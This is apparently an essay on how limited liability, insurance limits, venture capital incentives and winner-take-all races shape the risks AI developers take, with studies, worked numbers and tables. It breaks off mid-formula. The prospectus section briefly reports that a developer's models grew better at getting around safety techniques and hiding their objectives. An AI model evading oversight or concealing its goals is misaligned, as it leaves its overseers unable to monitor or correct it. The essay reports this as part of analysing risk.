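In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to collect clean-up costs from parent companies. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency can charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. Some regional federal courts had made a parent pay if it controlled an insolvent subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Others had made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court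 rejected the broader tests, so parents in some regions gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how limited liability affects pollution. Their data covered the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with plants that used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, ground pollution at the affected plants rose by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. These plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to make production improvements that reduce pollution. Output and employment barely changed, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more.

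The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. Shavell's model predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary cannot pay. Shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% around the oral arguments, so investors apparently expected those companies to benefit. Akey and Appel relied on companies' own emissions reports, although the agency audits them. Other rules on hazardous waste at working plants stayed in force throughout, which may have limited the increase.

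Texas provides a test in the opposite direction. In June 2001 it passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a form of insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examined what happened when companies could no longer rely on bankruptcy to avoid paying for environmental damage.

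Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28.3% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Departing companies had left behind about 16 orphan wells a month, meaning wells with no owner to seal them, and after the rule they left about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's short account of the research, reports that the decline came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

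Boomhower also found that blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. The estimated fall was 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout data covered Texas as a whole, so they do not show which companies became safer. The number of companies leaving the industry did not jump in Louisiana at the same time, so a national shock is unlikely to explain the closures in Texas.

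The Texas rule changed both how careful producers were and how much risky activity they undertook. The smallest four-fifths of producers cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. But the rule also brought in insurers, who set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, so some of the improvement may have come from their screening rather than from the loss of bankruptcy protection.

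If only small companies can escape liability, large ones have a reason to give them the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this possibility in work that exposed employees to serious disease. Years can pass between exposure and illness, which gives a company time to move the hazardous work elsewhere. They examined how many small companies entered each sector of the American economy between 1967 and 1980, while liability law was changing, and linked the legal changes to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Small companies can form for other reasons, so this evidence is less direct than the Texas study's.

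Old oil wells show a similar pattern. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells often change hands and are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. Wells that changed hands went on to produce about as much as others, but their owners were less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A small company can avoid this cost by going bankrupt before it seals the well.

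An AI group could do something similar by having a thinly funded subsidiary or an outside start-up run its riskiest systems. Boomhower's results suggest that such a company would take less care. They are weaker evidence about how far large developers would cut corners, since large drillers hardly changed their behaviour when the rule took effect. Harms from drilling were also common enough for insurers to judge a company by its record, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes.

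### Which AI developers could pay

In December 2025, Trout asked whether the main AI developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose this figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. The largest individual policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and a company can combine several to get coverage in the low tens of billions. The figure is not an estimate of the damage from an AI catastrophe, and the damage from the accident in the example above would be 500 times as large.

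Trout judged it extremely unlikely that Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought many start-ups would fail, because they owned little that creditors could seize and sell. Their main assets were algorithms and skilled staff, and staff in California are free to leave for a competitor. He considered Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors could rescue it or rush to sell.

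These companies have since grown enough to change the answers. The next table compares the valuations Trout used with the late-2026 figures given earlier, in billions of dollars. The last column shows how much of a $10,000 billion liability each company could cover by turning its entire value into cash, if that were possible.

| Developer | Value in Trout's test | Value in late 2026 | $20 billion as a share of the late-2026 value | Share of $10,000 billion covered |
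|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 300 | 1,250 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Anthropic | 60 | about 1,100 | 1.8% | 11% |
| xAI | 80 | 1,765 (all of SpaceX) | 1.1% | 17.7% |

Anthropic has about $248 billion in cash after going public, so it could now pay $20 billion without raising more. OpenAI could probably raise the money if its investors still believed in the business. Trout already considered xAI less likely to fail than other start-ups, partly because of Elon Musk's personal fortune, but limited liability means Musk would not have to use it to pay the company's debts. SpaceX held enough cash at the end of September to pay, but if its AI business is a separate subsidiary, it might be able to let the subsidiary go bankrupt instead. Small developers may still be unable to pay. Trout valued the French company Mistral at about $6 billion and the American start-up Imbue at about $1 billion, so a $20 billion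 judgment would exceed the value of either company.

The last column of the table overstates how much a company could pay, because a company's value depends mostly on profits that investors expect it to make later. An accident that did $10,000 billion of harm would probably destroy those expectations. Anthropic's cash alone would cover about 2.5% of such a claim, and victims would have to share that cash with other creditors. Suppose victims were owed $1,000 billion, suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken computing contracts, and only $248 billion remained. If all creditors were treated equally, the victims would get $191 billion, or 19 cents per dollar owed.

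The owners' incentives depend on everything they would lose in an accident, including future profits that victims could never collect. Owners with $1 trillion at stake would have a financial reason to spend something on safety even if their company could not pay for the worst accidents. In the example with gradual precautions, they would spend $2.4 billion a year, about an eighth of the best amount for society. The problem remains for the leading developers in late 2026, but it is less severe than when they were worth a tenth as much.

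Trout concluded that other problems, especially the race for market share, distort developers' decisions at least as much. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. That is a reasonable guess for sums of that size, but it doesn't show how they would behave if their companies faced the full cost of a catastrophe, which would exceed any cash reserve they could afford. His example does suggest that moderate increases in *A* may achieve little if a company's leaders are trying to win a race and expect an enormous prize.

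### What the prospectus disclosed and insurers exclude

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus covered risks, according to Nolan. The company warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether the models were behaving as intended. It also acknowledged that some of its staff were concerned about existential risk.

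Trout's figures support the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital that backs their policies. Even if they spent all of it on one accident, they would cover only 11% of a $10 trillion loss.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus described AI's risks to shareholders but left out its risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it mainly covers losses up to *A*. The rest of *H* has little bearing on what they should pay for a share. Chakravorti proposed that the company also publish a statement of the risks to the public. This could help regulators and potential victims, though it would not increase the company's liability.

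Trout found that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the AI accidents seen so far, such as copyright violations and false answers from chatbots. Few policies mentioned AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, so insurers could have to cover AI losses they had not accounted for in their premiums. Some had begun to exclude AI to avoid this. In November 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies.

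Catastrophes were largely uninsured even without AI exclusions. Trout called it all but certain that existing policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer will pay for a single mistake. With a limit of $5 million per claim, a company whose data breach led to 50 lawsuits would receive at most $5 million in total.

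If insurers exclude AI harms from their policies, a developer could become more careful about accidents it can afford, because it would have to pay the damages itself. But the exclusions would give its owners little more reason to guard against a catastrophe, since they could still lose no more than their investment, and victims would be left with less money.

### When nobody is left to sue

Damages deter a company only if someone survives to claim them and a court survives to award them. Let *s* be the probability that both do after an accident. The company's expected damages then become

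*p*(*x*) × *s* × min(*H*, *A*)

The value of *s* is close to 1 for most accidents but zero for human extinction, so expected damages for extinction are also zero, however much the company owns and whatever the law says. Its owners might still want very much to prevent extinction because they and their families would die too, but liability doesn't create that motive.

Trout accepted that commercial insurers cannot cover extinction. He expected precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce existential risk as well, to the extent that the risks share causes. Better monitoring might stop a model from disrupting a country's power grid and also from doing something much worse. A company that could be sued over the power grid would have a financial reason to pay for that monitoring, but not for a precaution that helped only against extinction, because such a precaution would not reduce the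 damages it owed.

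## Why venture funds reward long-odds strategies

Because damages do little to deter the largest harms, a developer's caution depends heavily on how much risk its investors want it to take. Venture capital funds have backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These funds raise money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, buy stakes in young companies, and profit when those companies go public or are sold. Most of the companies disappoint, so a fund's returns depend on the few that grow enormously.

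### A few investments earn most of the money

Venture returns follow a power law, so one or two investments produce most of a fund's gains. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reported results for hundreds of funds that Horsley Bridge, a large institution, had backed since 1985. About 6% of the investments, which took 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. If a $1 billion portfolio doubled in these proportions, that 6% would turn $45 million into $1.2 billion, and the other $955 million would shrink to $800 million.

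In both Dixon's and Chen's figures, the best venture funds stand out for the size of their successes. Dixon put the average return on investments that had grown more than tenfold at about 20 times the money invested for good funds and almost 70 times for the best. The best funds in Dixon's data also lost money on more of their investments than good funds did, but the worst funds lost often too, so frequent failure is not in itself a sign of skill. Chen, in *Why startups are hard*, found that good and outstanding funds lost money about equally often, and that the biggest winners produced about 90% of the outstanding funds' returns.

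Later figures show the same skew. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, cited data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that almost two thirds of the previous decade's financings lost money and fewer than 4% returned tenfold or more. Walker, in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, found that about 6% of start-ups were at some point valued at 50 times their first-round price, though investors may never have collected those gains. Two companies, xAI and the security firm Wiz, accounted for 81.2% of the value of all American venture exits in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the industry's trade association.

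Some investors have done well without enormous winners. In Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), a partner at Union Square Ventures described building a strong record from 1990 to 2005 on mid-sized successes, mainly by keeping failures below a third of his deals. Relying on mid-sized successes is harder for a large fund, because a $1 billion fund that typically owns 10% of a company at the time of sale needs its companies to sell for a combined $30 billion to triple its money. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that funds of $500 million or more held almost 58.7% of the industry's uninvested money in late 2025, up from 39.9% a decade earlier.

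A power law in start-up returns gives investors good reason to tolerate failures, but not to accept a lower average return. If a fund invests equally in twenty start-ups, nineteen fail and one returns sixty times the investment, the fund triples its money. If the one success returned only thirty times the investment, the fund would gain 50%, and its investors would have done better with twenty companies that each reliably doubled their money. The fund's managers may still prefer the riskier portfolio because of how they are paid.

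### Carried interest as an option

Fund managers typically receive an annual fee of 2% of the money that investors have committed, plus carried interest, a share of the fund's profits that is usually 20%. If investors put in *I* and the fund ends up worth *F*, the managers' carried interest is

0.2 × max(*F* − *I*, 0)

A fund manager's 20% share of profits is a fifth of a call option on the fund. Suppose a $1 billion fund can either break even for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of returning five times the money and a 90% chance of losing everything. The table shows the average results in millions of dollars, excluding the annual fee.

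| | Break even for certain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund | 1,000 | 500 |
| Managers' carried interest | 0 | 80 |
| Outside investors | 1,000 | 420 |

The gamble halves the fund's expected value but raises the managers' expected pay from nothing to $80 million. A certain 40% profit would also earn them $80 million, which is a fifth of $400 million, so they would prefer the gamble to any smaller certain profit.

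Spreading the money out removes most of this incentive. If the fund put $100 million into each of ten independent gambles with the same odds, it would make a profit only if at least three succeeded. The fund's expected value would still be $500 million, but the managers' expected carried interest would fall to $8.5 million. Carried interest is calculated on the fund's total profit, so a failure in one company reduces the managers' reward for a success in another.

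Managers who invest their own money in the fund can also lose it. If they supplied 2% of the fund, the gamble would cost them $10 million on average, far less than the carried interest they could expect. They would need to supply about 14% before the safe course became more attractive.

The prospect of raising another fund has a less predictable effect. Suppose the next fund would bring managers $200 million of fees over ten years, and they could not raise it if they lost everything. If breaking even would certainly keep investors loyal, managers would choose safety. But if breaking even gave them less than a 50% chance of raising the next fund, they would still prefer the gamble. Concern for reputation therefore restrains managers with good results more than those with mediocre ones. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* described three times the money paid in as a common threshold for an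 exemplary fund, and a manager far below it has little reputation to protect.

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes a lawsuit in which ordinary shareholders of the software company Good Technology claimed that venture investors on the board had refused a public offering because it would not have returned enough for them to earn carried interest. The investors held out for a better deal but never got one.

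But risky funds have not generally been bad for their investors. Broughman and Wansley cite research in which the 25% of venture funds with the most company-specific risk beat a market benchmark by 2.55% per quarter, while the 25% with the least fell short by 1.6%. Some of this difference may be luck, since one huge winner raises both a fund's measured risk and its return. The finding still counts against the idea that venture funds mostly take gambles like the one in the table.

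### How investors win founders over

A fund can spread its money over many companies, but a founder usually has most of her wealth and career tied to one. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors therefore want more risk than founders do and have to persuade founders to accept it. They illustrate this with a start-up that needs $20 million, half in a first round and half in a second. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious or a risky plan, and the investors cannot dictate that choice by contract. Early news about the business then arrives, the second round follows, and later news determines the sale price. Good and bad news are equally likely each time. The table shows the possible prices in millions of dollars.

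| Early news | Later news | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 12 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 25 | 50 |
| Good | Bad | 20 | 0 |
| Good | Good | 75 | 150 |
| Average | | 33 | 50 |

The risky plan is worth more on average, so a fund with many such investments would choose it. The founder in the model has no other wealth, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her money, so she values an even chance of $100 million or nothing no more than a guaranteed $25 million.

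If investors buy common shares like hers, she chooses the cautious plan. The risky one would raise her average payout from $13 million to $22.6 million, but once her dislike of risk is counted it would be worth slightly less to her. Investors can change her choice by buying preferred shares. The model uses a type called participating preferred, whose holders first get their investment back and then also take a percentage of what remains. If *V* is the sale price, *L* the amount that investors get back first, and *f* their percentage of the rest, the founder receives

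(1 − *f*) × max(*V* − *L*, 0)

Her shares have become a call option with an exercise price of *L*, here $20 million. The next table is based on Broughman and Wansley's assumptions, with first-round investors paying a fair price for the plan they expect her to choose. The last column gives, in millions of dollars, the certain sum she would value as much as her uncertain payout.

| Investors' shares | Founder's plan | Her average payout | Worth to her |
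|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Cautious | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| Common | Risky | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| Preferred | Cautious | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Preferred | Risky | 30.0 | 12.7 |

With preferred shares outstanding, the cautious plan leaves her nothing in two of the four outcomes and almost nothing in a third, so she has little to lose and takes the risk.

In this example, preferred shares correct excessive caution and everyone gains, but they can also overcorrect. Suppose the risky plan's two successes were worth $40 million and $80 million, for an average of $30 million, less than the cautious plan's $33 million. The founder would still choose the risky plan, because it would be worth $4.4 million to her, compared with $3.0 million for the cautious plan. This is asset substitution with preferred investors in place of lenders. If investors foresee the gamble, the founder bears its cost in advance, as a borrower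 does, and would do better to sell common shares. But Broughman and Wansley doubt that investors would agree to buy common shares, since investors almost always insist on preferred.

Many preferred shares are convertible instead of participating, and their effect is more mixed. In the earlier example, the start-up's preferred investors could take back $30 million or convert into 30% of the company. Ignoring debts, the other shareholders would get nothing at a price of $30 million, so they would welcome a gamble with an even chance of a price of zero or $60 million. At a price of $100 million, they would get $70 million. A gamble with an even chance of a price of $60 million or $140 million would give them an average of only $64 million, because investors would convert after a success and take part of the gain. Convertible preferred shares thus encourage gambling when a company is struggling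 and discourage it near the price at which investors convert.

### Early cash, job security and soft landings

Preferred shares encourage the founder to take risks but do not compensate her for bearing them. Investors could pay a higher price for the shares they buy, but that mostly gives her a larger piece of an uncertain payout. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors also compete by offering her protection from the risk.

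Broughman and Wansley compare two kinds of investor in their model. A monitor insists on enough control to replace the founder. Replacing her after bad early news raises the company's value by 10%, but she loses the satisfaction of running it, which she values at $2 million. A founder-friendly investor promises not to interfere. Taking money, risk and satisfaction into account, the founder values the monitor's offer at $14.70 million and the founder-friendly offer at $14.74 million. Broughman and Wansley chose their numbers to make the decision close.

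An early share sale decides the founder's choice. If the early news is good, the friendly investor pays her $2 million in cash for about 3% of what remains after investors get their $20 million back. The price is fair, so the investor loses nothing on average and the founder's average payout stays the same. But she no longer ends up with nothing if later news is bad, so the offer becomes worth $17.20 million to her. An investor can also tell founders that such a sale will be available only if they have pursued the ambitious plan.

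Broughman and Wansley quote a Silicon Valley lawyer who estimated that founders sell some shares in half of early funding rounds. Adam Neumann took $700 million out of the office-rental company WeWork through share sales and loans before its failed attempt to go public. Investors can also protect founders after a failure by finding them a new job or arranging for a larger company to buy the start-up mainly for its staff. Law professor Elizabeth Pollman describes in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, how such deals let founders "fail with honor" and preserve relationships that investors will need again.

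### Investors as monitors

Broughman and Wansley think venture investors often want more risk than founders do. Since the 1990s, most scholars have instead thought of these investors as monitors who stop founders from wasting money. Investors supply money in stages, take board seats and can replace a founder who misses targets. William Sahlman and Ronald Gilson, who developed this account, saw that preferred shares and stock options might tempt founders to gamble, but expected investors to restrain them.

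Investors have loosened their control over start-ups. Broughman and Wansley cite a study in which investors controlled 37.3% of start-up boards after the first main funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders had lost the chief executive's job within forty months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder within four years.

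Competition among investors could also explain this, since founders can choose whoever interferes least. Cheap cloud computing could too, because it made it practical for investors to place many small bets and supervise few of them. Broughman and Wansley accept that both may have contributed, but argue that competition alone should have led investors to offer higher prices rather than give up useful oversight. Their model explains why investors gave up oversight, but it does not show how much of the change came from a desire for risk.

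The evidence that investors push founders to grow faster is mostly anecdotal, because outsiders rarely see what happens in board meetings. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance start-up Zenefits, recalled that he planned to hire 20 salespeople in 2014 and that an investor on his board told him to hire five times as many. The company later let people sell insurance without the required licences. Such cases show that investors sometimes press for growth, but because scandals attract attention, they are a poor guide to how often investors' advice leads to misconduct.

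Investors can also gain influence when a company expands at a loss. A start-up that loses money on each sale needs new funding to survive, and the larger its accumulated losses, the less its founder gains from a modest success. In 2015, Sam Altman complained that many start-ups struggled to explain how they would ever make money on each customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since needed far more outside money than the start-ups he was criticising.

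### Why the leading AI developers are unusual

OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to a PitchBook figure cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The individual rounds suggest a somewhat lower share. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* listed $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) put the half-year total for all companies at $412.7 billion. These three rounds make up 53% of that total, or 49% without the $15 billion that Anthropic's investors had already promised.

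This concentration weakens the assumption that venture investors have spread their risks. A fund that put 53% of its money into two companies and divided the rest equally among eighteen would be about as exposed to individual failures as one that invested equally in six or seven. That calculation assumes the companies succeed or fail independently, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt most of them together. AI companies of all kinds received 86% of venture money in the half-year.

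The pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds are better protected, because venture capital is usually a small part of their holdings. But they also hold listed shares, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are exposed to the same risk. Concentration therefore gives these institutions a reason to be more cautious, though Axios noted that they had so far been very patient. Fund managers have more to gain from a long shot when their fund is concentrated because, as the ten separate gambles showed, diversification reduces the chance that one success will earn them carried interest.

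Preferred shares probably do little to encourage gambling at the largest developers. Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion of venture money by June 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, and its last round had valued it at $965 billion. Even if all of that money came with the usual right to repayment before common shareholders, Anthropic would have had to lose about 87% of its value before repayment left its founders with nothing. OpenAI, which had raised $181.9 billion and was valued at $852 billion, would have had to lose about 79%. At these valuations, the founders' stakes are close to ordinary shares, and they have a great deal to lose.

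The price also limits late investors' potential returns. For someone who bought Anthropic shares at the $965 billion valuation to make ten times their money, the company would need to be worth almost $10 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. Investors who bought years earlier at a small fraction of that price made a venture-style bet, but the newest investors are closer to ordinary shareholders in a large, fast-growing company.

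Large funding rounds can still pressure a developer to move quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.43 trillion, while PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) estimated its worth at closer to $1 trillion. The newsletter argued that OpenAI had to reach $70 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year to close the gap. Such a target gives a company a reason to release products sooner, whether or not its investors want it to take long shots.

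Founders and staff who sell some of their shares before a listing have less to lose if the company fails. A founder who sells a fifth of her $5 billion in shares keeps $1 billion even if the company collapses. In Broughman and Wansley's model, this makes her more willing to accept an ambitious plan, so founders' own aversion to risk does less to limit the risks a company takes. Staff waiting to sell have an interest in the next funding round going ahead and may press for it, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

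### Investors that also sell computing power

Much of the money going into AI does not come from venture funds. *资本即产能* (2026), a market survey by the Chinese business publication Huxiu, reports that corporate investors took part in deals that made up 87.9% of the value of American AI venture funding in 2026. Nvidia alone made more than $40 billion of equity investments in AI in the first four months of the year. These companies invest their own money, so the carried-interest mechanism, which gives fund managers 20% of the gains without a share of the losses, doesn't apply to them.

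Investors that also supply the developers have a different conflict of interest. Amazon's investment of up to $25 billion in Anthropic came with a cloud computing agreement worth over $100 billion across ten years, according to *Sub-$10M Seeds Fueling Agentic AI Infra for Enterprise Security, Compliance, Search*, a digest of venture news. If Amazon made a 30% profit on that contract, it would earn $30 billion, enough to cover the loss of its whole investment. Such a supplier wants its customer to buy more computing, even if ordinary shareholders would prefer a smaller training run.

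That is an interest in growth, but not necessarily in long odds. If Anthropic failed, it would stop paying for computing. Amazon's 14.6% stake was also worth about $160 billion at the offer price, so a 20% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost Amazon more than its entire assumed profit on the contract. A supplier whose stake has grown this much has strong financial reasons to avoid a gamble that could destroy its customer.

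### What changes when a developer goes public

Preferred shares normally convert into common shares when a company goes public, and their holders give up the right to be paid first. The start-up in the earlier example has $30 million of preferred shares that convert into 30% of the company. If it were worth $30 million, a gamble with even odds of leaving it worth zero or $50 million would lower its average value to $25 million. Before conversion, the founders and staff would get nothing by playing safe and $10 million on average by gambling. After conversion, they would get $21 million by playing safe and $17.5 million on average by gambling, so they would turn the gamble down.

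Conversion probably changed incentives only slightly at Anthropic, because the company was already worth far more than investors had put in. The listing matters more because it lets investors and staff sell their shares, subject to any agreed waiting period. Staff can diversify without the company arranging a sale, and venture funds can distribute shares or cash to the institutions that backed them.

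Managers who have made a large profit also have less reason to gamble. Suppose the $1 billion fund has grown to $5 billion, so its managers are due $800 million in carried interest. If they repeated the gamble with a 10% chance of a fivefold gain, their expected carried interest would fall to $480 million. Managers whose early bets on AI have paid off should therefore be more careful with those holdings than managers who are still trying to break even.

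But public shareholders can also apply pressure. In PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026), two Morgan Stanley executives warned that the stock market penalises companies that miss quarterly targets. Staff options also remain convex after a listing, particularly if the share price is close to or below the exercise price. Anthropic's founders and trust hold most of the formal power, so how much these pressures influence the company's decisions depends on them.

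Venture funds' incentive to back long-odds strategies may be shifting to younger developers. PitchBook-NVCA expected many funds to receive nothing from the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, and those funds still need a large success. Huxiu reported that start-ups raised a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to develop AI more capable than humans. Pipeline Road (2026), summarising an analysis of roughly 200 start-ups whose first rounds raised at least $100 million, reported that only about 1% had returned tenfold or more to first-round investors. Only a fifth had gone public or been acquired, so the final proportion may be higher. The founders and investors of a young laboratory valued at close to the amount it has raised have more reason to try something drastic than those of Anthropic.

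### Business risk and catastrophic risk

Investors bear business risk, the chance that a company will be worth much less than they hoped, but not most of the losses from a catastrophe. Broughman and Wansley warn in *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their article, that investors and founders can strike a bargain that benefits them both but exposes society to risks it never agreed to bear.

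Many strategies with long odds don't endanger anyone outside the company. A developer might bet on an unproven chip design, sell its services below cost to win customers, or build data centres before it has demand for them. Any of these could bankrupt it without making its models more dangerous. The last two could still raise catastrophic risk indirectly, because a company short of cash may neglect precautions.

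The connection is more direct when a company gains speed by cutting precautions. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who later became a venture investor, advises start-ups that need to grow fast to "let fires burn", or postpone problems that won't kill the company soon. He suggests that they might invest less in security and build quality checks only after failures occur. At the payments company PayPal, where he was an executive, this meant absorbing the cost of credit card fraud. But he accepts that synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, requires tighter control of risks.

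Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion could release a model six months early by skipping safety tests. This would raise its chance of winning a market worth $100 billion by 10 percentage points. It would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would destroy the company and cause $10 trillion of uncompensated harm to others. On average, the owners would gain $10 billion from the market and lose $1 billion from the added risk of an accident. Everyone else would lose $10 billion on average, so the early release would cost society $1 billion overall. A fund that owned 1% of the company would gain $90 million on average, even if it earned no carried interest and had no preference for long shots.

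A plan with little business risk can also raise the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that sold a reliable model with strong hacking abilities to anyone who would pay might earn steady profits. Investors who disliked volatility would welcome that plan, although it could endanger the public more than a bet on an unproven chip would.

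## How a race for a dominant position changes the taste for risk

A company with no debts and no venture investors can still have a reason to gamble if most of the prize in its market goes to whoever finishes first. A company in second place then gains a great deal by overtaking the leader and loses little by falling further behind, so its payoff is convex.

### A gamble that pays only because of the race

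Suppose two developers are one move from the end of a race. The leader stands at 10 and the laggard at 8, and whoever finishes ahead takes a prize worth $100 billion. The laggard can take a safe step of 1, but that brings it only to 9, so it always loses. Or it can take a gamble with a 30% chance of moving it forward by 4 and a 70% chance of moving it back by 10. The gamble sets the laggard back by 5.8 on average, but it wins 30% of the time, even if the leader takes a safe step to 11. The gamble is therefore worth an average of $30 billion to the laggard, and the safe step is worth nothing.

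The laggard's choice depends on what the runner-up gets. If a close runner-up gets a share of the prize and one that has collapsed to −2 gets nothing, the laggard would prefer the safe step when that share is above about 23%. If the runner-up gets the same share however far behind it finishes, the laggard would gamble unless the share is at least half.

An AI developer might gamble by pursuing an unproven research approach or by releasing a powerful model before testing is complete.

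### Who gambles and who plays safe

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends that competitors in a weak position seek variable results and those in a strong position seek steady ones. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leader in a long research race chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one.

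Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modelled two rivals who can change how variable their progress is but not its average speed. Patient rivals play safe when well ahead and take risks when well behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks while neither is far ahead, and one soon takes a clear lead. A close race can therefore involve more risk-taking than a lopsided one.

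The race from 10 and 8 is close enough for this to matter. The table shows the leader's chance of winning.

| Leader's move | Laggard steps safely | Laggard gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe step | 100% | 70% |
| Separate gamble with the same odds | 30% | 79% |
| Copies the laggard's move, with the same result | 100% | 100% |

If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it does better by gambling too, because it stays ahead if both fail. It does better still by copying the laggard's gamble, because the two then succeed or fail together.

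*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two laboratories that each choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together. The leader has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a longer lead, so it wants to choose the same line as its rival. The laggard wants to choose a different line and will sometimes accept a slightly less promising one to do so, which makes it fall further behind on average. If one line is much better than the other, both choose it.

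Schivardi and Schneider (2008) found a similar motive in companies facing a disruptive new design. An incumbent with a large market share can reduce its own risk by adopting the unproven design, because a rival with the same design then can't get far ahead. That choice may still be unsafe for everyone else. If a laggard released a dangerous kind of model and the leader copied it to protect its position, the public would face two such models.

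Cabral warned that his assumption of only two players was "quite important". He gave the example of a sailing race, in which the leading boat can copy every turn a single rival makes but can't copy a whole fleet. An AI developer with several close rivals can't copy all of them either.

A prize that goes only to the winner does not always lead companies to take too much risk. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) analyzed companies competing for a patent and found that the gap between the risks companies choose and those best for society depends on risk aversion and on how skewed the possible discovery dates are. Laggards may also give up. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should leave the race if it has no hope of becoming the favourite, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the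 leader's. In the example, a laggard that had to spend $40 billion on a gamble worth $30 billion would do better to quit.

### Tan's model of shared ruin

In these research races, a competitor that fails loses its position. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, revised from a December 2025 paper) considers a race in which failure could ruin everyone. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work.

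Under ordinary option theory, a company should be patient when an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a plant that will be worth either $180 million or $40 million, with equal odds. Building now earns $10 million on average. If the company can wait a year and find out which, it will build only in the good case and earn $40 million on average. But if there is more than a 75% chance that a rival will take the market during that year, it should build at once. In earlier models that Tan builds on, however, two rivals may both hold back despite the fear of pre-emption if the technology is uncertain enough.

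In Tan's model, *V* is the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying the AI, and π the probability that it works safely. More time spent on safety research raises π. *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The ruin parameter, *D*, is the cost that each player bears if the AI goes wrong, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

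Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

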